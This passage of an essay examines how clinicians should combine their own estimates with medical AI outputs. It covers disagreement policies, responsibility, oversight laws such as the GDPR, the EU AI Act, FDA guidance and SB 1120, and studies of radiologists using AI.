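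The opposite mistake is to multiply the odds when the doctor and the program rely on the same signs. Suppose an erratic heart rate leads her to put another baby's risk at 20% and also triggers the program's alert. Multiplying would raise her estimate to 54%. But if both rely on exactly the same sign, the alert adds no information and her estimate should stay at 20%. If she multiplied, she would mistakenly order the three-week course of antibiotics, which is justified only at 30% or more.

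The calculation is correct only if the alert performs as well among babies who look healthy to the doctor as it does among babies in general. It may perform worse, because infected babies who still look well may be at an early stage, with less disturbance in their heart rates. If the alert sounded for only 40% of them, the risk for the baby who was feeding well would be about 2.3% rather than 4.6%, and the doctor shouldn't start even a short course. A hospital could check this by having doctors write down their estimates before they see the alerts, then counting how many babies with each combination of estimate and alert result were infected.

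### Deferring to the system

When a clinician and an AI disagree about what to do, a more accurate estimate of the odds may not resolve the disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues discuss three policies: follow the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor.

For the first policy they cite Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who imagine a dermatologist diagnosing one skin disease while an algorithm diagnoses another with similar confidence. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to Grote and Berens, especially for a novice, because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they have reservations, since the dermatologist can't find out why the algorithm reached a different answer.

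Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate, reliable and better informed than any human practitioner. They argue that practitioners will then be obliged, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the system's, just as a general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's reading. But they think this obligation conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient decide together using shared information. In one of their examples, a patient called Mary would prefer hormone treatment, but an opaque system ranks the removal of both breasts higher. Her doctor can list the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why the system predicts that surgery will work so much better. Bjerring and Busch don't try to resolve the conflict.

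Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy alone doesn't make a system an expert whom clinicians should follow. Clinicians also use tacit knowledge from years of practice, and they listen to patients describe their illness in ways that may not fit a system's categories. The first objection doesn't apply to Bjerring and Busch, who discuss future systems that they assume are better than doctors, and it will weaken as real systems improve.

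The point about accuracy is stronger, at least for disagreements about action, because even perfect risk estimates don't settle how much worse a clot is than a bleed. Bjerring and Busch seem to accept this, since they say that doctor and patient can look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with the patient's central values. The obligation they argue for is easiest to defend as one about belief, for instance about which treatment is most likely to work. A doctor can meet that obligation without giving the treatment that the system ranks first.

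### Overruling the system

Many official documents call for people to be able to overrule AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, those who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association make similar recommendations for medicine.

Pozzi and colleagues complain that such documents don't explain when to use this power, so a clinician who simply dislikes algorithms may override a reliable one. They cite the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They also think the overruling approach leaves no room for compromise. For example, PE-TER's output might prompt Dr Parker to consider a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than a full one.

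The complaint about the middle course seems unfair, because a clinician who can override the system can still take as much of its advice as she likes. But the critics are right that the documents offer no help in using that power. Giving Dr Parker the final say doesn't help her choose between monitoring and anticoagulants.

### Asking another doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which the physician in charge must get a second opinion from another physician if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts hers. If the system confirms her diagnosis, she does not need to do anything more.

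They think disagreeing with a machine differs from disagreeing with a colleague. Two physicians can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, and both can take responsibility for the result. A diagnostic program doesn't respond to reasons, and a physician who adjusts its settings until the answer looks sensible is only confirming her own opinion. That was a fair description of most diagnostic programs in 2021. Clinicians can now question a language model, which will give reasons and may revise its answer, but it still can't take responsibility.

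To support the rule, Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say she may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But the accident doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct. If the colleague had been right in nine in ten of their past disagreements, she should think this diagnosis is probably right too. At most, the example shows that a living person has to answer for the treatment, and she can do that herself. It gives no reason to discount what a machine's output indicates about the patient.

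Under the rule, a second doctor would read the 200 scans out of 1,000 on which the first doctor and the program disagreed. This would be more accurate than always following the program only if the second doctor were right about more than 150 of them, which is doubtful if both doctors tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody would recheck the 50 scans that the first doctor and the program both got wrong.

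In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that physicians have the same burden of justification whether or not the machine agrees with them. Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement can wrongly reinforce a clinician's confidence, an effect known as false confirmation, and conclude that demanding justification only for disagreements is unwarranted. This goes too far, because the doctor and the program are right about 94% of the time when they agree, but even the better of the two is right only 75% of the time when they disagree. A hospital that can afford only 200 second opinions should use them for the disagreements. It should also check a sample of the agreements, since they contain half of the program's errors.

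Agreement means even less if the doctor has seen the output first. Kempt and Nagel warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that physicians may look at the machine's answer and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only after the physician has made her own diagnosis. That would suit a program that reads scans, but not the infection alert, whose purpose is to call the doctor to a baby she isn't already worried about.

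Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule also gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive and does little for places with too few experts. Where there is no doctor at all, they think the need for care outweighs their worries about responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues object that an embolism patient may not be able to wait for another doctor, who might recommend yet another treatment, such as drugs that dissolve clots. The two doctors could discuss their reasons, but they would still disagree with the system.

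If the dispute is about whether a clot is worse than a bleed, the patient is the obvious person to ask. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* includes shared decision-making among the ways to resolve such conflicts, but warns that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between rival experts they aren't equipped to assess. That is a good reason not to ask the patient whether PE-TER or Dr Parker has the better estimate of the bleeding risk, but a patient can say which outcome they fear more without assessing either of them.

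### Leaving the disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues think all three policies mistakenly assume that a disagreement must be settled in favour of either the clinician or the machine. They recommend treating the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and a reason for caution. The clinician could reconsider her diagnosis, repeat a test, look for more evidence, change a dose or refer the patient to another specialist. In their case, Dr Parker might settle on the short course of anticoagulants. They say this wouldn't overrule PE-TER, because without its recommendation she would have given no drugs.

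Looking for more options is good advice, but a compromise isn't always better than the alternatives. Among patients who had bled before, the full dose prevented 3 serious clots and caused 6 serious bleeds per 100. If clots and bleeds are equally bad, a short course that prevented 2 clots and caused 1 bleed would be better than both the full dose and monitoring, but one that prevented 1 clot and caused 2 bleeds would be worse than monitoring. The disagreement is a reason for Dr Parker to look up these figures, but it doesn't by itself make the short course a good choice. If PE-TER recommended the full dose only because it had no record of the earlier bleeding, she should correct the record and run it again rather than compromise.

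Pozzi and colleagues reject a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much and both the clinician and the system may be wrong. They leave more explicit criteria to future research. A hospital could still have a rule for a particular kind of case, such as babies with infection alerts. It would need one most when there is no time to investigate. If Dr Parker can't find out why PE-TER recommended the full dose before the patient needs treatment, she still has to choose, and the advice to be cautious won't help her when the drugs and the monitoring each guard against a different danger.

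## Meeting the duties owed to the patient

Dr Parker's patient will live with the result whether she chooses anticoagulants or monitoring. People who act only for themselves can gamble on an AI's output without owing anyone an explanation, but a doctor can't. Suppose the neonatal doctor gives antibiotics to a baby with an alert, the culture comes back negative, and the drugs damage the baby's hearing. Her decision was right, because the risk of infection was 20% and the threshold for treatment was 5%. The parents may still ask who is responsible, why she did it, and why nobody consulted them. Telling them that treatment had the best expected outcome would answer only some of their questions.

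### Answering for the decision

Some ethicists think black-box algorithms create a *responsibility gap*. They argue that a doctor who can't explain how an algorithm reached its result doesn't properly understand what she is using, so nobody can hold her responsible when the result is wrong. Durán and Jongsma reply that few doctors could fully explain an MRI scanner either. Doctors are still responsible for how they use one, including for mistakes the machine causes, because they have enough control over it. People also generally accept the explanations doctors give after the fact, so full technical transparency may be too much to demand of AI.

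The comparison with MRI holds only to the extent that doctors can tell when the machine has gone wrong. If a patient moves in the scanner, the image blurs and a radiologist notices, but an infection alert sounds the same whether the program has detected an early infection or a quirk of the recording. In their response to critics, Durán and Jongsma say physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and its quality, and notice if their own skills are declining. A doctor may be unable to judge the output if the alert depends on patterns no doctor can recognise, but she can more easily judge the input by checking that the sensor is in place and that nobody was handling the baby when the alert sounded.

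Someone can have to answer for a decision without being to blame for it. If the doctor checked the sensor, examined the baby and knew the alert's record in her unit, she did nothing wrong, but she still owes the parents an explanation for the hearing loss. If nobody had tested the program on babies this premature, the managers who installed it are more to blame than she is.

Durán and Jongsma add that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as accounting for it afterwards. Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* centres on this idea, contrasting responsibility *for* a decision with responsibility *in* making it. A person who thinks only about blame might sincerely be ready to accept it if things go wrong, yet do nothing to prevent that.

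In Babushkina's example, someone is deciding whether to adopt an animal as a family pet without being able to see it. The only information comes from a program that gives a percentage for how likely the animal is to be a dog. Unknown to the user, it looks for snow, like the program that told huskies from wolves. Babushkina's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adopting the animal is right only if it is a dog.
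2. The person therefore needs good grounds for believing that it is a dog.
3. The program's output is the only ground available, so the person has a duty to ask whether it is a good reason for that belief.
4. If it isn't, the person doesn't know enough to choose.

Babushkina concludes that people should never use AI in a decision without some further way of checking the truth. Someone who can't check should hold off, or accept that they are taking a moral risk.

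The duty to evaluate the output is convincing, but the fourth step doesn't apply to the infection alert. Leaving the animal at the shelter for another day does little harm, whereas withholding antibiotics for another day could kill an infected baby. The alert is a poor reason to believe that the baby is infected, but it is a good reason to believe that his risk is about 20%, and that is enough for the doctor to choose. Her duty is to examine the grounds for this belief about his risk. Babushkina also compares relying on an AI to asking a stranger or flipping a coin, because none of them guarantees the truth. But a blood culture doesn't guarantee it either, and the alert, unlike a coin flip, is evidence of infection because it goes off almost five times as often for infected babies as for healthy ones.

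The doctor doesn't have to do all of this examining herself. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism can guide action only if the person acting has a justification available to her, and that institutions typically have to divide the work of providing it. This seems right for anyone who has to answer to a patient. A doctor who doesn't know whether the alert is reliable can't give the parents an adequate answer, even if the program is excellent. She can if her colleagues have compared the alerts with blood cultures and she knows what they found.

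### What reliability can't supply

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify belief. But they argue that a decision with serious consequences for someone else also needs moral justification, which requires that people can contest the decision and hold somebody accountable for it. A reliable black box doesn't let people do either. Their main example is COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner can't argue with the program or tell it about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues recommend surrounding such outputs with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures.

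This is a weaker objection to black boxes than it may seem. If a judge hears the prisoner's new evidence and can set the score aside, the prisoner can contest the decision without being able to dispute how the program produced the score. Durán and Jongsma could agree with this, since they also separate justified belief from justified action.

It does add something to their view, though. Their two groups of physicians disagree about how to weigh infection against side effects, but Smart and colleagues' requirements would apply even if everyone agreed about every probability and harm. If a unit had a pump that started antibiotics whenever the alert sounded, and parents had nobody to talk to, the babies might do as well as in any other hospital, but the parents would have a legitimate complaint.

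Parents may also know that a nurse was changing the baby when the alert sounded, which is a reason to doubt the alert. Or they might know that several relatives lost their hearing after taking antibiotics, which is a reason to choose a different drug even if the alert is correct. In an emergency, the doctor may have to give the first dose before she hears any of this. A chance to object afterwards is still useful if most of the course remains, but it is much less useful to a patient whose surgeon has already removed a tumour.

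### Giving the patient a choice

Some critics fear that AI will bring back paternalism by ranking treatments according to how long patients live, when some patients would rather avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma answer that the threat comes from offering only one treatment, not from opacity. A fully transparent program could be just as paternalistic. In their view, the doctor has to be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, but doesn't have to explain the algorithm.

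They give professional judgement a large role for similar reasons. Doctors dispute many diagnoses and disagree about which risks are acceptable, and Durán and Jongsma see no convincing way for an algorithm to settle such trade-offs by itself. So they think doctors shouldn't follow even a reliable recommendation blindly. But a doctor who follows a well-designed protocol while watching for exceptions isn't following it blindly.

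Durán and Jongsma are right that imposing a single option threatens autonomy, but a longer list doesn't always remove the threat. A patient who can choose among five treatments may still be misled if the program left out a sixth because it shortens life by a month. Opacity is part of the problem because it makes the omission harder to notice, as it does with any values hidden in an output. A single option also isn't always objectionable. If only one antibiotic works against an infection, adding useless ones to the list doesn't increase the patient's autonomy, and the patient can still choose whether to take the one that works.

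The doctor has to explain what the parents need to know in order to choose. She can tell them that about one in five babies with an alert is infected, what an untreated infection can do, what side effects the drugs have, and that she will stop them if the culture is negative. She doesn't need to understand the program to say any of this. If they ask why she wants to treat a baby who looks well, she has to mention the alert to answer honestly.

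She may be unable to tell them why the alert sounded for their son in particular, which matters if the explanation could change their decision. If he was born at 26 weeks, for example, she should tell them that his risk is nearer 40%, but she can get that figure from the unit's records. She owes the parents her reasons for treating him, which are the alert's track record and the likely effects of the drugs. Explaining how the program works would be useful mainly if it gave them reason to doubt that record.

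### The case for using what works

The history of medicine counts against the view that it is wrong to treat patients on the basis of an unexplained output. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Withholding these drugs until somebody could explain them would have left patients in avoidable pain and distress.

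Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed people. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies, which remove far more tissue than other breast cancer operations, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial the people who took them had more cancer and more deaths. In each case, patients would have been safer with a treatment that had done well in trials, even if nobody could explain how it worked. Human judgement is often hard to explain too. An experienced nurse may be right that a baby "looks wrong" without being able to say why.

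Turning down a more accurate program also harms patients. Suppose a readable program detects 40 of the unit's 50 infections, and an opaque one would detect 45 with no more false alerts. By choosing the readable program, the hospital misses five more infections in every 1,000 babies. Its doctors would owe those five families an explanation, and preferring a program they could understand isn't a very good one.

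In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to some authors' suggestion that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. An interpretable system could then help more patients despite being less accurate. If doctors acted on 90% of the readable program's correct alerts but only 70% of the opaque one's, they would promptly treat 36 infected babies with the readable program and about 32 with the other. But this is a reason to choose the readable program only while doctors prefer it, and the hospital might change their minds by showing them the results.

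Véliz and colleagues accept that doctors have long used processes they didn't understand, but point out two ways algorithms differ from aspirin. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. How aspirin works is also a natural fact, while how an algorithm works depends on people.

The contrast between constant drugs and changing algorithms is a matter of degree. A developer can freeze a program, and antibiotics become less effective as bacteria evolve. Doctors can deal with both kinds of change by continuing to test. The human choices built into an algorithm matter more for what a doctor owes her patients. Somebody decided which babies to count as infected in the training data and how high the score must be before the alert sounds, whereas nobody chose to have aspirin irritate the stomach. Parents can reasonably ask why those choices were made,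 and the people who made them can answer even if the program is a black box.

People who defend the use of unexplained AI by comparing it to aspirin should ask for the same kind of evidence that supports aspirin. Doctors are justified in prescribing a drug they can't explain when trials show that patients do better with it. Evidence that a program predicts accurately doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use it, as the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma showed.

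### Where the law draws the line

Several laws try to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that determines it.

| Law | Wording | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| **US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 520(o)** | Exempts certain software if its makers don't intend clinicians to "rely primarily" on it | Software makers |
| **EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22** | Restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Organisations that control personal data |
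| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Requires systems that "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" | Developers of high-risk systems |
| **California's SB 1120** | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity | Health plans and insurers |

The American test decides whether a program counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. To be exempt, a program must meet four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so needn't rely primarily on them. The FDA's current interpretation is in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which isn't legally binding. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)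 reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions that weren't in the statute.

According to the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also thinks urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. For example, it doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to if the program estimates the risk for the next 24 hours. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

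The infection alert would count as a device because the decision is urgent and because the program analyses a continuous signal from the baby's body, which another of the conditions for exemption rules out. Doctors could still rely on it if its maker met the FDA's requirements for devices, as the maker of the fully automated retinopathy program did. American law therefore permits primary reliance and uses it to decide which software needs more scrutiny.

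The guidance is less clear about what it means to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA suggests that makers describe in plain language how they developed the program, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, and that the program flag missing inputs for the clinician. Much of this resembles Durán and Formanek's reliability indicators. A doctor could read it all, conclude that the program is excellent, and follow its recommendations for that reason. She would have good grounds for doing so, but she would still seem to be relying primarily on the program. The FDA adds that seeing how the program's logic applied to the particular patient is helpful, but she can't see this if the program is a black box.

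Another of the FDA's conditions comes close to Durán and Jongsma's view of choice. The FDA regards a program as merely supporting a clinician if it offers a list of options, but not if it issues a specific directive. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its rules against programs that give one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as they meet the other conditions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, with stricter conditions for health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are close to what Smart and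 colleagues ask for.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have a person approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

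A hospital whose protocol gives antibiotics to every baby with an alert also draws strongly on a score. It is an open question whether a court would extend the ruling from loans to treatment, and how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A doctor who correctly compares a 20% risk with a 5% threshold lets the score decide, but it would be odd if the law treated her as less involved than a colleague who ignored the numbers.

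The AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override them, understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, and it doesn't specify how often a competent overseer should disagree. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed uses. These include emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so the right wouldn't cover the infection alert.

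The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A hospital needs to check which timetable is in force for its software.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the strictest of the four about who decides, but it covers only insurers' decisions on whether care is medically necessary. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law doesn't stop software from approving care. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense, because a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, while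 a wrongful refusal can harm the patient's health. SB 1120 also bars software from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". Every probability comes from a group, so this presumably means the software must also consider facts about the individual. The law doesn't set a minimum time for the review or prevent the physician from seeing the software's answer first.

None of these laws depends on whether the clinician believes the output. They concern pragmatic trust, though their criteria differ slightly from Ganapini's. For the baby who had also stopped breathing, the alert could be a sufficient reason to treat without being the sole reason, or even clearly the primary one.

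### Whether a signature changes anything

Suppose a doctor has to sign for antibiotics each time the alert sounds, and she signs all 200 times. The same babies get the same drugs as if the pump had started automatically, so her signature might seem to be a formality.

That depends on what she would have done if something had been wrong. A doctor who checks the sensor every time and never finds a fault would have the same record as one who signs without looking. If one alert in 100 came from a fault that a careful doctor would spot, she would have a 13% chance of seeing none in 200 alerts. If one in 20 did, the chance would be less than 1 in 25,000, and a perfect record of agreement would be strong evidence that she wasn't checking. A hospital could find out more directly by running drills with alerts from detached sensors. In Utah, the physicians reviewing the prescription program queried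 9% of the renewals it recommended, so their approval wasn't a formality.

European data protection authorities take a similar view of Article 22. Their guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. SB 1120 requires the physician to review the case, so a signature without a review wouldn't comply, although the lack of review might be hard to prove. The American test is easier to satisfy because it depends on how the maker intends clinicians to use the software. A maker could meet it even if many clinicians agreed with every recommendation.

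A signature also makes the doctor answerable for the decision. This is valuable if it encourages her to check or gives the parents somebody to question, but unfair if she has twenty seconds for each alert and takes the blame for errors she had no chance of catching. It can also make patients less safe, because managers who think a doctor is checking every alert may see less need to test the program. If nobody has time to look, the hospital would be more honest if it admitted that the step is automatic, named the people who chose to automate it, and made sure the parents could reach a doctor with the power to stop the drugs.

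## Finding out what clinicians do with AI outputs

A doctor who signs for antibiotics after all 200 alerts may believe that every baby with an alert is infected, or she may put each baby's risk at 20% and treat as a precaution. She would order the same first dose either way, so a record of it doesn't show which she believed. But she would go on to order the three-week course only if she believed the baby was infected, because that course isn't justified when the risk is below 30%.

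When a doctor gives no treatment, it is just as hard to tell whether the AI changed her mind. Suppose an alert led her to raise her estimate of a healthy-looking baby's risk from 1% to 4.6%, just short of the 5% treatment threshold. The drug chart would not show this large change in her belief, because she would still give no treatment. Researchers therefore have to measure belief and action separately to find out how clinicians respond to an AI.

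### What researchers can measure

Stated trust is the easiest to measure. Researchers use a questionnaire to ask clinicians how far they agree with statements such as "This model is trustworthy". The answers describe an attitude to the system in general, and Everett and colleagues found that people's attitudes and behaviour can diverge. A clinician's estimate of how likely a particular patient is to have a disease is better evidence of whether she believes a particular output. Her decisions, such as ordering a biopsy, show what she is prepared to do about it.

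Researchers learn more from clinicians' estimates and decisions if they collect them both before and after the clinicians see the output. Otherwise they can't tell whether a radiologist who agrees with the program was persuaded by it or had already reached the same view. But a second look at a scan can change a radiologist's mind even without an AI, so it also helps to choose at random which clinicians see the output.

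### Scores and recall decisions in breast ultrasound

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, recorded both an estimate and a decision for every case. Six radiologists read ultrasound images of 258 breast lumps, half of them cancers. They gave each lump a score from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant) and decided whether to recall the patient for a biopsy or other tests. After a two-week break they read the same images again, this time with the output of a program called Vis-BUS.

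The radiologists' pooled AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 with the program. AUROC, also called AUC, is the share of all possible pairs of one cancer and one benign lump in which the cancer got the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The study's 129 cancers and 129 benign lumps make 16,641 pairs, so the improvement is equivalent to ranking about 530 more pairs correctly.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a radiologist became equally more suspicious of every lump, her AUROC would stay the same, but she might recall many more patients. To find out whether decisions improved, Kwon and colleagues compared the recall decisions with the final diagnoses. The share of correct decisions rose from 79.1% to 83.9% (p = 0.061). If the program made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 6% of the time. By convention, researchers call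 a result significant only if that figure is below 5%.

The non-significant result doesn't rule out a change. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 11.9, which would mean about 30 more correct decisions per radiologist. The results also don't establish that the program improved the scores more than the decisions, because an improvement of the same size is harder to detect in a yes-or-no decision, which carries less information than a score.

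The results for individual radiologists are more revealing than the average. The counts below follow from the percentages that Kwon and colleagues report.

| Radiologist's experience | AUROC | Cancers recalled, of 129 | Benign lumps recalled, of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17 years** | 0.944 → 0.952 | 117 → 125 | 32 → 47 |
| **38 years** | 0.942 → 0.970 | 123 → 126 | 31 → 35 |
| **1 year** | 0.890 → 0.941 | 125 → 126 | 76 → 50 |

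The radiologist with 38 years' experience ranked the lumps considerably better with the program but made one fewer correct decision. The radiologist with 17 years' experience hardly changed the ranking but recalled 23 more patients, as if the program had lowered the threshold for recall. That radiologist's accuracy fell, but accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equal errors. If a missed cancer is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary recall, that radiologist's decisions improved.

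All of these figures warrant caution. Some of the authors are from Barreleye, the company that makes Vis-BUS. Every radiologist read the images without the program first, so practice or memory could explain some of the improvement. The radiologists also knew that about half the lumps were cancers, a far higher proportion than in most clinics.

### Estimates that move while the advice stays the same

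Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, had 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals each assess seven CT scans with lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The participants counted the nodules, estimated the probability of cancer, and advised on follow-up, with options ranging from none to prompt tests. Then they saw an AI's findings and could revise their answers.

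In the 140 assessments, the radiologists changed their estimate of the probability of cancer 32 times and their follow-up advice 12 times, so in at least 20 assessments they changed the estimate but not the advice. They could still have been willing to act on the AI's output in those cases, because a change in belief doesn't always call for a change in advice. Suppose a radiologist advises prompt tests for any patient whose risk of cancer is above 10%. If the AI raises her estimate from 20% to 35%, she has no reason to change her advice, but a much smaller rise, from 9% to 11%, would give her one.

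Ewals and colleagues give other reasons why an assessment might stay the same. The AI's output may have matched the radiologist's assessment, or she may have rightly thought it was wrong. The AI may also have detected an extra nodule that didn't matter because she had already reported a larger and more suspicious one. A matching output can still affect confidence, since the radiologists' confidence in their follow-up advice changed in 28 assessments and rose in 22 of those.

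Of the 12 changes in advice, seven replaced wrong advice with correct advice and one did the reverse. But all seven scans came from patients who had lung cancer, and most of the changes were towards a higher estimate or earlier follow-up, so the study was a poor test of whether the AI would also cause unnecessary alarm. Some of the authors worked for Philips, which sells medical imaging equipment.

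The radiologists' stated trust did not match how they used the AI. Ewals and colleagues gave half of them a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and margins, to explain the AI's estimate. This group's trust scores fell during the study, while those of the group without explanations didn't change significantly. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they revised their assessments. Some radiologists had noticed that nodules with the same listed features got different probabilities, which is a sensible reason for doubt. But two experts had written the feature lists by hand, which the radiologists didn't know, so the inconsistency was partly a product of the experiment.

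### How radiologists combine an AI's estimate with their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each condition, and separately recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI program's probabilities, or both. Sixty-eight of them read the same X-rays with and without the program, so the researchers could see how each person's estimates changed.

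The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, shrinking the average gap by about 18%. But on average their estimates got no closer to the correct answer, which the study defined as the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average error by 4%. The program's output improved estimates when it gave a condition a very low probability and made them worse when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

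To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the program gives that output when the condition is present than when it is absent. If b and d are both 1, the formula is the odds calculation for combining an examination with the infection alert. The best fit was b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the program much less weight than their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. The infection alert should multiply the odds of infection by 4.75. A doctor who gave it a weight of 0.26 would multiply them by only about 1.5, raising a 5% estimate to about 7% instead of 20%.

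Underweighting can't explain why the program sometimes made estimates worse, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still improves it. The researchers attribute the harm to *signal dependence neglect*, which is treating the program's output as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of all patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts this patient's chance at 50%. For X-rays that look like this to her, the program usually gives about 70% if the condition is present and about 40% if it isn't. This time it gives 40%, so she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the output as independent of her reading, she compares the 40% with the 10% for all patients and raises her estimate. The researchers calculate that signal dependence neglect would move the estimate in the wrong direction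 in 22.5% of assessments.

These findings describe average tendencies, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the program. The researchers also couldn't observe what each radiologist saw in an X-ray, so they had to estimate what an ideal reasoner in her place would have concluded.

### Treatment decisions in the same experiment

The radiologists' treatment and follow-up recommendations showed a similar pattern of errors. With the program, they made fewer wrong recommendations when they had been unsure, and more when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Overall, about 73% of their recommendations matched the specialists' answer.

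The researchers used the radiologists' estimate and recommendation for each case to infer how they weighed the two kinds of error. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability of the condition is above about 33%. So if a radiologist put a condition at 20% and advised no follow-up, her advice was consistent with that threshold. If the condition was present, her estimate was too low or she was unlucky, but she did act on what she believed. The threshold only describes how radiologists behave, though, and it could be the wrong one for patients.

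Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI's probabilities should decide each case. The answer depends on how much a missed condition costs compared with about $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, but in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's output. An ideal reasoner would do better with the output, but the radiologists in the experiment often did worse with it. Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists working alone means that nobody has to combine two overlapping estimates.

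This recommendation depends on the radiologists' mistakes being hard to correct. Agarwal and colleagues allow that training might help, in which case many more patients would benefit from a radiologist using the AI. They also judged accuracy against the opinions of five specialists, so if the specialists tended to make the same mistakes as the other radiologists, the program would have been scored as wrong in cases where it was right. The program used only the X-ray, and a newer system that also used the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

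### Following wrong advice

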